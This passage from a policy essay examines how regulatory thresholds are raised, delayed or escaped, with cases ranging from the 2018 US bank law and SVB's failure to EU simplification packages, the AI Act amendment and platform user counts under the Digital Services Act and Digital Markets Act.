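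This was accurate but incomplete. The bill did ease several rules for small lenders, but a bank with $5 billion in assets was already far below the $50 billion threshold and gained nothing when it rose. The bill's mortgage provision counted banks below $10 billion as small. Regions, which Smithy had described as part of a "community-based" group, had $120 billion, twelve times that limit.

Small banks made good representatives partly because they have branches and customers in every state, so senators hear from them at home. Tester alone had 32 meetings with Montana bank officials. Small banks also hadn't caused the 2008 crisis, and few voters resented them. Because Crapo combined their relief with the higher threshold in one bill, a senator who wanted to help them had to accept both. Cam Fine, who then led the community banks' trade association, later told Slodysko and Sweet that the bill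 couldn't have passed without a broad coalition that included mid-sized banks and Wall Street. The mid-sized banks could hardly have won those votes by themselves either.

### What the lobbying figures count

Companies and trade groups that named Crapo's bill in their lobbying disclosures spent more than $400 million on lobbying in 2017 and 2018, by Slodysko and Sweet's count. That total covers all their lobbying, including on taxes and trade, because American disclosure forms don't divide an organisation's spending among the bills and issues it lists. It also includes the seven months after the bill became law. Slodysko and Sweet put the cost of the campaign for the bill at tens of millions of dollars.

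The disclosures also omit campaign donations and advertisements, such as the ads the American Bankers Association bought for $125,000 to thank Tester. Heitkamp, Tester and Donnelly together received about $926,000 from the banking industry in the 2018 election cycle, more than any other senators. Some of that money was probably a reward for the bill, but donors also give more to candidates in close races.

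SVB itself spent comparatively little, a little over half a million dollars on federal lobbying in the three years after Becker's statement, according to The Lever. The Intercept reported that one of the bank's hired lobbyists, a former aide to the House majority leader, worked on the bill from October 2017 until it became law in May 2018. That July, the bank began lobbying the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation for the first time in at least nine years, but the disclosure forms don't record what it asked for. SVB was one of almost 400 financial institutions that lobbied for the law, according to Senate testimony by Vallardes (2023).

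These figures can't show how much the lobbying mattered. The banks asked for much the same change in 2015 and didn't get it, and the biggest difference between then and 2018 was who held power in Washington. Lobbying probably affected the bill's contents more than Congress's willingness to pass one.

### What Congress changed and what the Fed changed

The 2018 law didn't simply replace one number with another. The Congressional Research Service's *S. 2155 and Enhanced Regulation for Large Banks* lists the thresholds for each duty before and after the bill, including these:

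| Duty or power | Threshold under Dodd-Frank | Threshold under the 2018 law |
|---|---|---|
| Stress tests run by the Fed | $50 billion | $100 billion |
| Stress tests run by the bank itself | $10 billion | $250 billion, or $100 billion if the Fed chooses |
| Liquidity requirements | $50 billion | $250 billion, or $100 billion if the Fed chooses |
| Living wills | $50 billion | $250 billion, or $100 billion if the Fed chooses |
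| Risk committee | $10 billion | $50 billion, or lower if the Fed chooses |
| Special approval for acquisitions | $50 billion | $250 billion |

Congress released banks with $50 billion to $100 billion in assets from nearly all the stricter rules, and let the Fed decide whether to keep them for banks between $100 billion and $250 billion. The Fed's 2019 "tailoring" rule sorted large banks into four categories by size and other signs of risk, such as foreign business and reliance on short-term funding from financial markets. The lightest category covered most banks between $100 billion and $250 billion. For banks in that category, the Fed dropped the stress tests that banks ran themselves and held its own only every two years.

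This kind of discretion can protect the public only while the regulator wants to use it. Randal Quarles, the Fed's vice chair for supervision under Trump, led the loosening. His successor, Michael Barr, proposed stricter capital rules for every bank above $100 billion in July 2023, but the Fed hadn't adopted them when he left the post in February 2025.

### Whether the old rules would have saved the bank

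Levitt, Johnson and Doherty (2023) point out in *SVB CEO Greg Becker lobbied the government to relax some Dodd-Frank provisions* that SVB had only just passed $50 billion when Congress changed the law. By early 2022 it had about $220 billion. Start-ups had deposited huge sums during the pandemic, and the bank put much of the money into bonds that paid very little interest. When interest rates rose, those bonds lost value because new ones paid more. In March 2023 the bank revealed that it needed to repair its finances. More than 90% of its deposits were uninsured, so customers rushed to withdraw their money.

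Barr led the Fed's own review, which appeared seven weeks later (Federal Reserve, 2023). It found that SVB's managers failed to control the bank's risks and that supervisors didn't see how vulnerable the bank had become as it grew. When supervisors did find problems, they didn't make the bank fix them quickly enough. SVB had 31 unresolved supervisory warnings when it failed, three times the average for similar banks. The review also found that the 2019 rules and a change in supervisory policy had lowered standards and encouraged supervisors to be less assertive.

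To test the last finding, the review's chapter on regulation, from the Federal Reserve, estimates how SVB would have done under the old rules. Its clearest result concerns the liquidity coverage ratio:

liquidity coverage ratio = easily sold assets ÷ net cash outflows expected in a 30-day crisis

The full version of the rule requires a ratio of at least 100%. SVB would have had about 91% in December 2022 and 83% in February 2023, shortfalls of roughly $8 billion and $14 billion. It would have had to find more liquid assets or change its business, and to publish the ratio every quarter.

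The extra money wouldn't have stopped the run. A $14 billion shortfall at 83% coverage implies that the rule assumed about $80 billion of outflows over 30 days. SVB's depositors withdrew about $40 billion on 9 March and were trying to withdraw another $100 billion the next day. The better argument for the old rule is that it would have forced the bank to confront the problem months or years earlier, when it could still have raised money calmly.

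The review also complicates the common claim that Congress caused this gap by raising the $50 billion threshold, because SVB would have faced the full liquidity rule under a separate trigger in the regulators' own rules, which they removed in 2019. That trigger was foreign exposure above $10 billion, which SVB had from 2020 on. SVB would have passed a lighter version of the rule, which reduces expected outflows by 30%, since its ratio under that version stayed at about 102% throughout its last year. The Fed adds that SVB might have kept its foreign business below $10 billion to avoid the full rule. Firms often stay just below a threshold, as banks do when they bunch just below $10 billion in assets.

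The change to the rules on capital, which absorbs a bank's losses, is weaker evidence. Under the old rules, SVB would have had to subtract losses on the bonds it classed as available for sale. That would have reduced its main capital ratio from 12.1% to 10.4%, still well above the 7% it needed to avoid restrictions. Most of the damage came from losses of about $15 billion on bonds it classed as "held to maturity", which neither the old rules nor the new ones required it to subtract.

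Stress tests are the most disputed part. Under the old rules, SVB would have had a Fed stress test every year from 2020, but the new rules delayed its first until 2024. The economist Dean Baker told The Intercept that the tests consider sharp increases in interest rates and would presumably have exposed the problem. But in the Fed's severe scenarios for 2020, 2021 and 2022, short-term rates stayed near zero or fell there, and long-term rates also fell, as they usually do in a recession. Lower rates make existing bonds more valuable, so in those scenarios SVB's bonds would have looked like protection against the crisis.

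The defenders of the 2018 law are therefore right about the Fed's own tests. Kupiec (2023) went further in Senate testimony, arguing that models and simulations had distracted examiners from risks that were obvious in SVB's regular reports. The American Action Forum's *A Mea Culpa From the Fed on the Failure of Silicon Valley* blames inflation and the Fed's own rate increases, and treats the focus on the 2018 law as a way of avoiding that subject. But their argument is weaker for the tests that banks ran themselves. SVB would have had to design scenarios around its own weaknesses, and because it held so many long-term bonds, it should have considered rising rates. Its managers might not have done so, given how many supervisory warnings they left unresolved.

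The Fed's inspector general, who investigates the agency independently, put more of the blame on supervisory staff than Barr did. According to the law firm Davis Polk, the inspector general didn't accept that the looser rules had made supervision less intense, except while SVB had between $50 billion and $100 billion in assets. Congress had taken banks in that range out of the stricter regime. SVB grew through the range in about three years, and reached the size of a major bank with supervision meant for a smaller one.

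Officials still disagree about why SVB failed. Michelle Bowman, who voted for the 2019 rules and now holds Barr's old post, hired a consulting firm, Starling Trust Sciences, for another review. In its initial findings in September 2026, the firm blamed a "culture of risk aversion" among supervisors rather than deregulation, according to Law360's *Fed 'Risk Aversion' Contributed To SVB's Failure, Report Says*. The preliminary report adds little new evidence so far, as it assesses the conclusions of three earlier government reviews, according to Campbell (2026), in *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later*. Its focus on supervisors is also unsurprising, because the Federal Reserve's *Independent Review of the 2023 U.S. Bank Failures* describes the purpose as finding shortcomings in supervision. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who also has a stake in the answer as one of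 the 2018 law's fiercest opponents, objected in a letter on the website of the Senate Banking Committee (2026) that Quarles had chaired another recent Starling report.

Taken together, the reviews suggest that the higher threshold and the looser rules made the failure more likely, but that bad management and slow supervision did more to cause it. This mixed result helped the law survive, because its defenders could always point to other real causes.

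Warren and Representative Katie Porter introduced a bill to restore the $50 billion threshold within a week of the failure. The Hill's *Warren, Porter unveil bill to undo Trump-era Dodd-Frank rollback after Silicon Valley* explains that it would have put banks above that size back under strict oversight and Dodd-Frank's stress tests. LegiScan's *US SB817* (2023) shows that the Senate version went to the Banking Committee on 15 March 2023 and no further. It expired with that Congress in January 2025. The failure was one of the largest in American banking history, but it didn't produce another coalition like the one of 2018. Nobody had organised to lower the threshold on the scale that banks had lobbied for years to raise it.

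### The tax form for online sellers

In 2025 Congress restored an old threshold, but the old one was looser than the one it replaced. Marketplaces and payment services such as eBay, Etsy and PayPal report the payments sellers receive through them to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) on Form 1099-K, and send the seller a copy. From 2011 they had to do this only for sellers who received more than $20,000 in more than 200 transactions in a year. In March 2021 Congress cut the amount to $600 and dropped the transaction test, starting with payments made in 2022. The change didn't affect the tax anyone owed, but legislators expected sellers to declare more income if the IRS had a record of it. Congressional estimators put the extra revenue at about $8 billion over ten years.

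The lower threshold would also have covered many people who owed nothing. The form shows gross payments, so someone who bought a sofa for $1,500 and sold it for $700 could receive one without making a profit. The IRS expected about 44 million forms for 2023 at the $600 threshold.

Here the platforms organised the opposition. They would have had to collect tax numbers from millions of occasional sellers, some of whom might have stopped selling. Companies including eBay, Etsy, PayPal and Airbnb formed the Coalition for 1099-K Fairness, which spoke mostly about casual sellers and very small businesses. These sellers were a more accurate public face than community banks had been in 2018, because they would be the ones receiving the forms. But the platforms, unlike individual sellers, had the money and staff to keep lobbying for years.

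The IRS never applied the $600 threshold. In December 2022, about five weeks before the first forms were due, it announced a year's delay. It announced another in November 2023, and a year later it set out a gradual reduction that would have reached $600 for payments made in 2026. In July 2025 a Republican Congress retroactively reversed the 2021 change and restored the old test as part of a large tax and spending law.

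| Payments made in | Threshold that Congress set in 2021 | Threshold that the IRS applied |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $600 | $20,000 and 200 transactions |
| 2023 | $600 | $20,000 and 200 transactions |
| 2024 | $600 | $5,000 |
| 2025 | $600, until the repeal in July | $20,000 and 200 transactions, after a plan for $2,500 |

### Why delay helps repeal

Each delay made the 2021 threshold easier to repeal. Sellers never got used to the forms, and the IRS never came to rely on them. Before a rule takes effect, people have little reason to make the investments that, in Patashnik's account, protect a law. The IRS also couldn't show how much unreported income the forms would have revealed, so supporters of the $600 threshold had only an estimate to set against the complaints. By 2025 Congress could present the repeal as keeping things mostly as they were, although in legal terms it was raising a threshold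 more than thirtyfold.

A delay also sets a new deadline for opponents to organise around. Every autumn from 2022 to 2024, the platforms could warn that millions of people were about to get confusing tax forms. The IRS strengthened their case by citing the likely confusion as a reason to wait.

However, the IRS postponed the rule because it was unpopular and hard to administer, and Congress might have repealed it for those reasons even if it had started on time. The IRS could also have used the extra years to make the forms clearer, in which case the delay might have helped the threshold survive.

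Long transition periods can have the same effect as delays, and SVB benefited from one under Dodd-Frank. After passing $50 billion, it was due to submit its first capital plan in April 2019 and have its first Fed stress test in 2020. On 2 July 2018, the Fed gave the bank more time to meet some of the requirements. Four days later, the Fed's public statement on the new law made the extension unnecessary. Much of the stricter regime that Becker had warned about in 2015 therefore never applied to his bank. Another transition period began when SVB later passed $100 billion, and the bank failed before that period ended.

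## How EU simplification packages move many thresholds at once

American banks needed years of lobbying and a change of government to get one threshold raised. Since 2025, the European Commission has proposed simplification packages, or omnibuses, which are single bills that amend several laws at once to reduce burdens on business. One package exempted most of the companies that EU sustainability reporting rules had covered. Another delayed much of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, which contains the 10^25 FLOP threshold.

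### A single vote and a deadline

Legislators would have to defend a higher threshold if it were the only change in a bill. In a package, they vote on it together with simpler forms, later deadlines and help for small firms. American senators faced a similar choice in 2018, when they had to accept a higher threshold for large banks to get relief for small ones. Members of the European Parliament also have little chance to vote on single items separately at the end, because negotiators have usually agreed the text with the Council by then. The Council of the EU's *Outcome of the European Parliament's first reading* (2026) describes the final vote on the AI package. Two political groups tabled 14 amendments, but members would vote on them only if they first passed a procedural motion. Members adopted only the negotiated text.

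Both packages came shortly before companies had to comply with some of the duties. Companies were about to spend money complying with rules that might soon change, which was a good argument for acting quickly. Legislators postponed the duties in the sustainability laws first and settled the thresholds afterwards. A postponement is easier to agree on because it leaves open who will have to comply. It also gives opponents of the duties more time, as it did with the American tax form for online sellers.

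Two digital bills suggest that a deadline can speed up agreement. The Commission published both on 19 November 2025. One proposed to delay AI Act duties due to start on 2 August 2026, and the other proposed to amend the EU's data laws and had no such deadline. The law firm A&O Shearman's *Digital Omnibus on AI* predicted that legislators might agree on the AI bill before the summer, while the data bill would take the usual time. The AI bill entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the deadline. National governments asked in June for more time to examine the data bill, and in September the *Joint Industry Letter Digital Omnibus* (2026) was still urging them to improve it before they agreed on a common position. The deadline may not explain the whole difference, because the data bill also reopens the rules on personal data, which probably makes it harder to agree on.

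### The sustainability thresholds

The Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive of 2022 required large companies to report publicly on their environmental and social effects. The Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive of 2024 required a much smaller group of very large companies to look for human rights abuses and environmental damage in their operations and supply chains, and to address any they found.

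On 26 February 2025 the Commission proposed two directives to change these laws. The first, nicknamed "stop the clock", only postponed duties, and the Parliament and the Council adopted it within two months. The second contained the new thresholds and took a year. The Council gave its final approval on 24 February 2026, according to A&O Shearman's *Omnibus I Directive Published In OJ*.

| Duty | Original threshold | Commission's proposal | Adopted threshold |
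|---|---|---|---|
| Sustainability reporting | Any two of: 250 employees, €50 million turnover, €25 million balance sheet | Over 1,000 employees, and over either €50 million turnover or €25 million balance sheet | Over 1,000 employees and over €450 million turnover |
| Due diligence | Over 1,000 employees and over €450 million turnover | No change | Over 5,000 employees and over €1.5 billion turnover |

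JD Supra's *EU Sustainability Omnibus Published in the Official Journal* explains that the original rules required a company to report if it met two of three criteria. A company now has to report only if it exceeds both of two much higher thresholds. A manufacturer with 2,000 employees and €300 million in turnover met the original test and would have met the Commission's proposed one, but it doesn't have to report under the adopted directive. Inflation can't explain the change, because the Commission had already raised the two financial criteria by a quarter in 2023 to account for rising prices, and the package then raised the turnover threshold ninefold.

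In the Commission's proposal, which EU Monitor reproduces, the €450 million threshold only determined which reporting companies could choose whether to publish a further report on how much of their business counts as green under EU rules. Legislators made it a condition for having to report at all. They also raised the due diligence threshold, which the Commission had not proposed to change. *Breakdown* (2025), a comparison of the negotiating texts, notes that this increase followed the positions of both the Council and the Parliament. Once legislators are amending a law, they can therefore change even the thresholds that the Commission left out of its proposal.

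The Commission estimated that its proposal would take about 80% of companies out of the reporting rules. The adopted threshold is higher, so the actual share must be larger. According to the European Parliament's *Certain corporate sustainability reporting and due diligence requirements (Omnibus I)*, companies that had to report for 2024 but fall below the new threshold do not have to report for 2025 and 2026.

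Legislators justified the new reporting threshold by its effect on costs. In recital 7 of the adopted directive, they cite a report on European competitiveness in which Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank, called the reporting rules "a major source of regulatory burden". Concern about costs explains why they wanted a higher threshold, but not why 1,000 employees is the right number.

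The package also helps suppliers that were never above the threshold. Large companies had been passing some of their reporting costs on to these suppliers by asking them for information. The directive now limits what large companies can demand from suppliers with fewer than 1,000 employees. This is probably the best argument for the package as relief for smaller businesses.

Business associations pushed for the cuts, and ExxonMobil was among the most outspoken critics of the due diligence law. In May 2025, German Chancellor Friedrich Merz and French President Emmanuel Macron called for the EU to scrap it. Environmental and human rights groups opposed the package, as did some large companies, including Unilever, Nestlé and Mars, which warned in January 2025 that reopening the laws would undermine legal certainty. Patashnik's work on durable reforms suggests why companies that had prepared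 early might defend the rules, but these companies didn't have enough influence to save the thresholds.

### How the Commission prepared the proposal

Under Better Regulation, the Commission's own rules for preparing legislation, a proposal with significant effects normally needs an impact assessment, which compares the options and their likely consequences, and a public consultation of at least twelve weeks. The Commission did neither for the sustainability package, citing urgency. Civil society organisations complained about the due diligence part to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates bad administration in EU institutions but can't overturn their decisions.

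In the European Ombudsman's *Recommendation on the European Commission’s compliance with ‘Better Regulation’ rules* (2025), Anjinho found shortcomings in this and two other cases, on farm policy and migrant smuggling, that together amounted to maladministration. The Commission had no definition of urgency. Its only record of the decision to skip an impact assessment was an e-mail from a senior official that gave no reason. Commission departments normally get ten working days to comment on a draft, or 48 hours in urgent cases, but here they had less than 24 hours, from Friday evening to Saturday evening. Most of the people the Commission invited to its consultation meetings in February 2025 represented industry. Anjinho also noted that the Commission's website called simplification a priority, and that being a priority did not make it an emergency.

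The Commission replied that the Better Regulation rules aren't legally binding and allow exceptions. It argued that companies were about to face demanding duties and that a slower process would have prolonged their uncertainty. It added that it had used the impact assessments for the original laws, with some updated figures. The complainants persuasively answered that those assessments had supported a broad scope and firm obligations. If conditions had changed so much that the law needed amending before it applied, the Commission needed new evidence.

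Anjinho left it to the Parliament and the Council to judge whether the evidence was sufficient, so her finding shows that the Commission prepared the proposal badly, but not that the thresholds are wrong. Even a proper impact assessment might have missed the biggest change to the due diligence law, the 5,000-employee threshold, because the Commission never proposed it.

The European Ombudsman's intervention also came too late to affect the result. She published her recommendation in November 2025, after the Council and the Parliament had both taken positions, and closed the case in June 2026, three months after the directive entered into force. In between, the Commission published criteria for urgency. According to the Ombudsman's *Decision on the European Commission’s compliance with its ‘Better Regulation’ rules* (2026), one of these is a "political context creating a need for urgent action",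 which is broad enough that it would cover almost any proposal the Commission's leaders care about. The Commission also promised to record and explain future exceptions. ClientEarth, an environmental law group, still objects that the meetings increasingly replacing ordinary consultations give large lobbies too much weight.

### A new class of company

The EU has long given lighter treatment to small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs), which have fewer than 250 employees and stay below certain financial limits. In May 2025 the Commission defined a class just above them, the small mid-caps. These companies have fewer than 750 employees and either at most €150 million in turnover or at most €129 million on their balance sheet. Each limit is exactly three times the corresponding SME limit.

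The German AI association KIBV (2026) argued that the AI Act should support these companies too, because a firm that has just outgrown SME status still has much the same trouble with compliance and raising money. This is a fair criticism of a sharp cut-off at 250 employees, but the new class creates another at 750, where a growing company can make the same complaint. The new cut-off will affect fewer companies, since far fewer have around 750 employees than around 250.

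The Commission proposed to use the new limit in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Organisations with fewer than 250 employees don't have to keep records of how they process personal data, and the proposal would extend this exemption to those with fewer than 750. The existing exemption is narrow because a small firm loses it if its processing is more than occasional, and most firms process their employees' data every month to pay them. Under the proposal, a firm below the threshold would need records only for high-risk processing. A company with 40 employees could benefit more from this change than from the higher threshold, because it is already below 250. The 2026 amendment of the AI Act did not change the GDPR threshold. The Commission sent its GDPR proposal to the Parliament and the Council in a separate package.

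The AI Act now takes its definition of small mid-caps from a recommendation that the Commission adopted by itself. If the Commission later raised the limits in that recommendation, it might change who gets relief under the AI Act without a vote on the Act. Lawyers could dispute whether the Act's reference includes later changes to the recommendation.

### The 2026 amendment of the AI Act

Most of the AI package concerns "high-risk" AI systems. Some are used for sensitive purposes, such as screening job applicants, and others are parts of regulated products, such as medical devices. Their providers have to manage risks, document the system and test it. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), officially Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, explains in its recitals that the technical standards for doing this were late and that national authorities weren't ready.

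The European Commission had proposed that the duties begin a set time after it confirmed that standards and other support were available, or on a final date if that came first. Its slide presentation *AI Omnibus* (2025) defended this "flexible mechanism" to national officials, but many preferred certainty. In the Council of the EU's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026), Denmark welcomed definitive deadlines and Ireland called fixed extensions essential for legal certainty. Legislators kept only the final dates.

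| High-risk systems | Original start | Commission's proposal | Adopted start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive uses, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | Six months after the Commission's confirmation, by 2 December 2027 at the latest | 2 December 2027 |
| Parts of regulated products | 2 August 2027 | Twelve months after the confirmation, by 2 August 2028 at the latest | 2 August 2028 |

Fixed dates let companies plan, and they remove a Commission decision that companies could have lobbied to delay. But the duties won't start earlier if the standards are ready sooner. If the standards are late again, supporters of another delay can repeat the same argument.

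The 16-month postponement also exempts some systems for good, because the AI Act covers high-risk systems already on the market when the duties start only if their design later changes significantly. (Systems for public authorities have to comply by August 2030 in any case.) For example, a company that began selling hiring software in March 2027 would have had to comply under the original dates. It can now keep selling that software to private employers after December 2027 without meeting the high-risk requirements, unless it significantly changes the design.

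The amendment lightens duties for small mid-caps without removing them. These companies can use a simplified form for technical documentation and get priority access to an EU-level scheme for testing AI under supervision. For most violations, a larger company can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but the maximum for a small mid-cap is now the lower of the two. For a small mid-cap with a turnover of €100 million, the maximum falls from €15 million to €3 million. Small mid-caps don't get the lower maximum for using prohibited AI, although SMEs do.

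Legislators also changed the covered group without changing a number. They moved machinery to a list of products to which most of the AI Act doesn't directly apply. They also gave the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose AI, sole responsibility for AI systems built into very large online platforms. The Digital Services Act's threshold of 45 million users therefore now also helps determine who supervises a company's AI.

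A simplification package can also preserve or strengthen parts of a law. Legislators used the AI omnibus to ban AI systems for making sexual images of people without their consent. They also kept a duty to register certain systems that providers consider exempt from the high-risk rules, although the Commission, supported by France and Sweden, had proposed dropping that duty. Agence Europe's *EU27 propose new amendments to Omnibus on AI* describes national governments moving further and further from the Commission's text, partly by asking for stricter limits on the use of sensitive personal data.

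The threshold of 10^25 FLOP in Article 51 also stayed unchanged. France had asked in the Council to raise it to 10^26, but the adopted text, reproduced in the nonprofit Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), amends no article between 50 and 56. The deadline may have helped, because a rush that makes it easy to pass what is already in a package can also make it harder to add something new. Finland warned against anything that could complicate the bill and push its adoption closer to August. A late request can still succeed if enough governments want it, as the ban on sexual images did.

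### Overlapping duties and missing evidence

Companies reasonably complain about overlapping laws. The industry letter of September 2026 lists the GDPR, the AI Act, three laws on cybersecurity and digital resilience, and further rules for particular sectors. A company that makes an AI medical device may have to prove much the same thing under more than one of them. The AI package addresses some of this overlap. Under certain conditions, a high-risk system that meets the EU's product cybersecurity law automatically meets the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements. The Commission must also specify by August 2027 which AI Act duties it can limit because product law already gives equal or better protection.

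These changes remove duplicate work for companies of every size without requiring a higher threshold. Raising a threshold releases the companies that fall below it from the whole duty, including the parts that no other law covers. The relatively high cost of paperwork is a fair reason to spare a company with 300 employees from writing a sustainability report. It is a much weaker reason to exempt a company with 4,000 employees and €1 billion in turnover, which the due diligence law no longer covers.

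Critics who call the packages deregulation without proper evidence therefore have a strong case on the sustainability thresholds. Their case is weaker on the AI delay, because the Ombudsman's findings don't cover that package and the standards were verifiably late. Requiring companies to comply before they could find out how would have wasted money and perhaps discredited the law. But the late standards don't justify keeping systems that reach the market during the delay exempt after it ends. Legislators could have postponed the duties to December 2027 and applied them from then on to every system sold after 2 August 2026.

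## How firms dispute the count or stay below the line

Legislators raised the sustainability thresholds in a public vote. A firm can also escape a threshold without an amendment, by getting a regulator or court to count differently or by keeping its own number low. Thresholds based on users make this easier, because people can reasonably disagree about who counts as a user.

### Which of Zalando's visitors count

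The German fashion retailer Zalando sells its own stock and also lets outside sellers offer goods on the same site. It counts as an online platform under the Digital Services Act only because of the outside sellers, since the Act defines platforms as services that host other people's information. In April 2023 the European Commission designated Zalando as a very large platform with more than 83 million monthly users. Zalando replied that only about 30 million of them counted, which is below the threshold of 45 million.

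Zalando based its figure on the value of the outside sellers' sales. But the Act counts everyone who sees an outside seller's information, even if they buy nothing. Zalando couldn't tell which visitors had seen it, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The General Court dismisses Zalando's appeal against the designation* (2025). When Zalando and an outside seller offered the same item, they shared one product page, and customers saw who was selling it only after choosing a size. The General Court, which hears challenges to Commission decisions, therefore let the Commission count all 83 million visitors.

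Better records might have helped Zalando. The Commission's January 2026 designation of WhatsApp covered only Channels, a feature for broadcasting to followers, because WhatsApp could count Channels users separately from people who only send private messages.

Zalando appealed to the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, in November 2025 (Digital Policy Alert, *Zalando filed appeal before Court of Justice of the European Union*). According to Retail Insight Network, Zalando argues that the General Court used an inaccurate count and wrongly made platforms prove that they should not have been designated. The second argument has some merit, since the Commission imposes the duties. But only Zalando can collect the data, and few companies would collect it if they could win by failing to do so.

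Some companies near the threshold don't dispute the count. In August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT, Reddit and the gaming platform Roblox after all three declared at least 45 million users, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. Rijo (2026), in *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users*, gives Roblox's figure as 46.6 million, less than 4% above the threshold. Declaring a low count would have been risky, because the Commission can use any other information it has instead of a company's own figure.

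### Amazon's challenge to the number itself

Amazon challenged the threshold itself rather than the count of its users. It argued that online marketplaces don't pose the risks to society that the Act is meant to address. It also argued that legislators could have chosen a less burdensome test, such as judging each platform on its social and economic effects or letting a platform with more than 45 million users show that it shouldn't be covered.

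In *Amazon EU Sàrl v Commission* (2025), the EU General Court rejected both arguments. It asked only whether the threshold was "manifestly inappropriate", because legislators have wide discretion over political and economic choices. The Commission had considered judging platforms case by case, but expected this to take longer, cost more and create legal uncertainty. Amazon didn't dispute the extra time or cost. Its better argument was that the rule affects so few platforms that the Commission could handle the extra work. The court answered that the work would delay the duties and use up resources the Commission needed for supervision.

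The judgment makes a numeric threshold fairly safe from legal challenge, but it doesn't show that 45 million is the best number. Legislators had to show only that a marketplace with that many users could expose a large number of people to illegal or dangerous products. The judges added that EU legislators don't always need an impact assessment, so it would also be hard to overturn the new sustainability thresholds just because the Commission never prepared one. Amazon told AFP that it intended to appeal (*EU court confirms Amazon subject to bloc's digital rules*, 2025).

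### The judgments on supervisory fees

The Commission lost a case about how it counts users. Designated services pay for their supervision in proportion to their number of users. Their own counts were hard to compare because services used different methods and some kept their figures confidential. So for the 2023 fees, the Commission bought data from two analytics companies, Sensor Tower and Similarweb, and applied one method to every service. TikTok and Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, sued.

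TikTok wanted the Commission to use the figures that companies had reported themselves. In *TikTok Technology v Commission* (2025), the EU General Court accepted a common method, since a fair division of the cost depends on how large each service is relative to the others. But the court ruled that the Commission should have put the method in a delegated act, so that national experts, the Parliament and the Council could scrutinise it, instead of attaching it to each company's fee decision.

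The judges annulled the 2023 fee decisions on TikTok and Meta but kept their effects for a limited time, so both companies still had to pay. According to Brussels Signal's *Meta and TikTok defeat European Commission in court on DSA fees* (2025), the Commission has at most 12 months from when the judgments become final to correct the procedure. Both judgments were under appeal in March 2026, when the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) listed eleven pending cases about fees. Every company had still paid its share of the €54.8 million charged in 2025.

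The judgment could also affect which platforms are covered, because the judges held that "active recipients" must mean the same thing for fees and for designation. Garot, in *On the importance of “average monthly active recipients” (AMAR)*, argues that the Commission should now have to set one method for every purpose. Zalando also wants a common method, and told Euronews (2025) that the law is applied unevenly without one. A single method would settle some disputes, but companies would have good reason to lobby over it, because narrowing the definition of a user would attract far less notice than raising the threshold and could exempt a platform just as effectively.

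### The Digital Markets Act and the right to rebut

The Digital Markets Act already uses a presumption like the one Amazon wanted. It restricts what "gatekeepers" can do, for example by forbidding them to favour their own products in rankings. Article 3 presumes that a company is a gatekeeper if it meets all of these tests:

- It had EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three financial years, or an average market value of at least €75 billion in the last one, and it offers the same service in at least three member states.
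- That service had at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU in the last financial year.
- The service reached both user numbers in each of the last three financial years.

Legislators bargained hard over the first test. Andreas Schwab, the German conservative who led the Parliament's work on the bill, wanted much higher thresholds so that the law would focus on the largest American companies.

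| Version | EU turnover | Market value |
|---|---|---|
| Commission's proposal, 2020 | €6.5 billion | €65 billion |
| Schwab's draft, 2021 | €10 billion | €100 billion |
| Parliament's position, 2021 | €8 billion | €80 billion |
| Adopted law, 2022 | €7.5 billion | €75 billion |

Schwab also wanted to cover only companies with at least two of the listed kinds of service. That condition would probably have mattered more than the higher numbers. The Commission later designated ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, and the travel company Booking for only one service each.

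A company above the thresholds can argue that its service is an exception and isn't an important gateway between businesses and their customers. In September 2023 the Commission accepted such arguments at once for Google's Gmail, Microsoft's Outlook.com and Samsung's web browser. It accepted them for Apple's iMessage and Microsoft's Bing, Edge and advertising service only after a five-month investigation. Microsoft could point out that Bing and Edge were small compared with Google's search engine and browser, and Apple could point out that people used iMessage mainly for personal messages.

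ByteDance had a weaker case, arguing that its market value came mostly from its business in China and that TikTok was a challenger to the established social networks. In *ByteDance v Commission* (2024), the General Court replied that a high global value, together with TikTok's many European users, showed that the company had the money and potential to profit from those users. TikTok might have been a challenger in 2018, but within a few years it had grown to about half the size of Facebook or Instagram, even after Meta and YouTube launched rival video features. A company must "manifestly" call the presumption into question, so a plausible argument about competition is not enough. ByteDance appealed.

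Companies have also tried to change the count. Apple claimed that Safari was three browsers, one each for its phones, tablets and computers, and that only the phone version had enough users. The Commission treated Safari as one service. The Act also forbids companies from splitting up a service to get below the thresholds.

Meta got Facebook Marketplace's designation withdrawn by changing how people used the service. It acted against businesses selling to consumers there, and the Commission found that fewer than 10,000 business users remained in 2024 and withdrew the designation in April 2025. Whether this counts as avoidance depends on what legislators wanted. If the Act is meant to protect businesses that depend on a platform, Marketplace became less relevant to that aim as they left, but some of them may have lost a useful place to sell.

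The Commission can also designate a service below the thresholds, as it did in 2024 with the iPad's operating system, which had slightly too few users but eleven times as many business users as the test required. These cases suggest that Amazon was right that officials can examine a small number of services individually, although the Commission needed five months to investigate iMessage and three of Microsoft's services.

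### Wikipedia and the UK thresholds

The UK's Online Safety Act of 2023 combines user numbers with features. Under regulations made in 2025, a service that has a system for recommending content enters Category 1, which carries the heaviest duties, if it has more than 34 million monthly UK users, about half the population. The threshold drops to 7 million if the service also lets users forward or share what others post.

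The Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that runs Wikipedia, challenged these regulations in the High Court. It feared that the definition of a recommender system was broad enough to include tools that Wikipedia's volunteers use to check new articles. Category 1 services must let adult users verify their identity and filter out people who haven't. This might reduce abuse from anonymous accounts on a social network, but on Wikipedia it might let a verified vandal stop anonymous volunteers from repairing an article.

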